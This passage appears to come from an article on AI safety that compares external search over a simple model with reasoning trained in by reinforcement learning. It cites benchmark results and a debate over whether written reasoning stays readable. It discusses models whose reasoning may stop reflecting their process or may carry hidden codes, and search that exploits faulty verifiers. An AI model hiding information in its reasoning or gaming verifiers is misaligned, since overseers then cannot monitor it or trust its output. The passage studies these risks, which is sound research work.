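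Methods with equal token budgets may have unequal information. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks. With 1,000 tokens, best-of-n solved 80%, reasoning alone 60%, and a loop that revised programs after feedback 58%. With 5,000 tokens, the loop solved 93%, compared with 78% for best-of-n and 73% for reasoning alone. The loop's advantage may come from the information in the feedback rather than from a better use of tokens.

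### Search outside the model or reasoning trained into it

How easily developers can repair a component also matters to a disagreement about safety. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a post written soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model, argues for systems that call a simpler language model many times, for example to build a tree of thoughts. It opposes open-ended reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for solving hard problems.

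The post argues that a model trained mainly to imitate human text has little incentive to plan ahead or exceed human ability, and that people can read the text passed between calls. Reinforcement learning rewards any reasoning that leads to the right result, so the written steps may stop reflecting how the model reached its answer, or may carry information that only the model can use.

External search also lets developers replace a faulty verifier without retraining the generator. Yang and colleagues did this and gained 77 correct programs from answers they already had. External search with 200 verified samples also let Gemini 1.5 Pro beat o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained for long reasoning, on all four test sets above, though the margins were small on three of them and the cost per question was high.

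The best reply to the post argues that if a system is going to reach a given level of ability anyway, it is better to get there with a weaker text generator and trained, written reasoning than with a stronger generator that does more of the work internally. People can monitor written reasoning, and developers can discourage hidden codes by paraphrasing it during training. The author objects to taking the level of ability as given, because the first priority should be not to build dangerously capable systems at all. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether developers can be persuaded to stop short of that level.

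The evidence on readability is mixed. Another commenter warns that written reasoning reflects only part of the model's internal computation. As the experiments on outcome rewards showed, training doesn't guarantee informative reasoning, but developers can make it more informative.

External search can exploit a verifier without any training, as AlphaEvolve did, and developers can replace a faulty verifier only after someone notices the fault. External search also offers less protection when the generator has already been trained with RLVR, as today's reasoning models have been. A new selector can reject the shortcuts such a model writes, but it can't supply correct answers that the model no longer produces.
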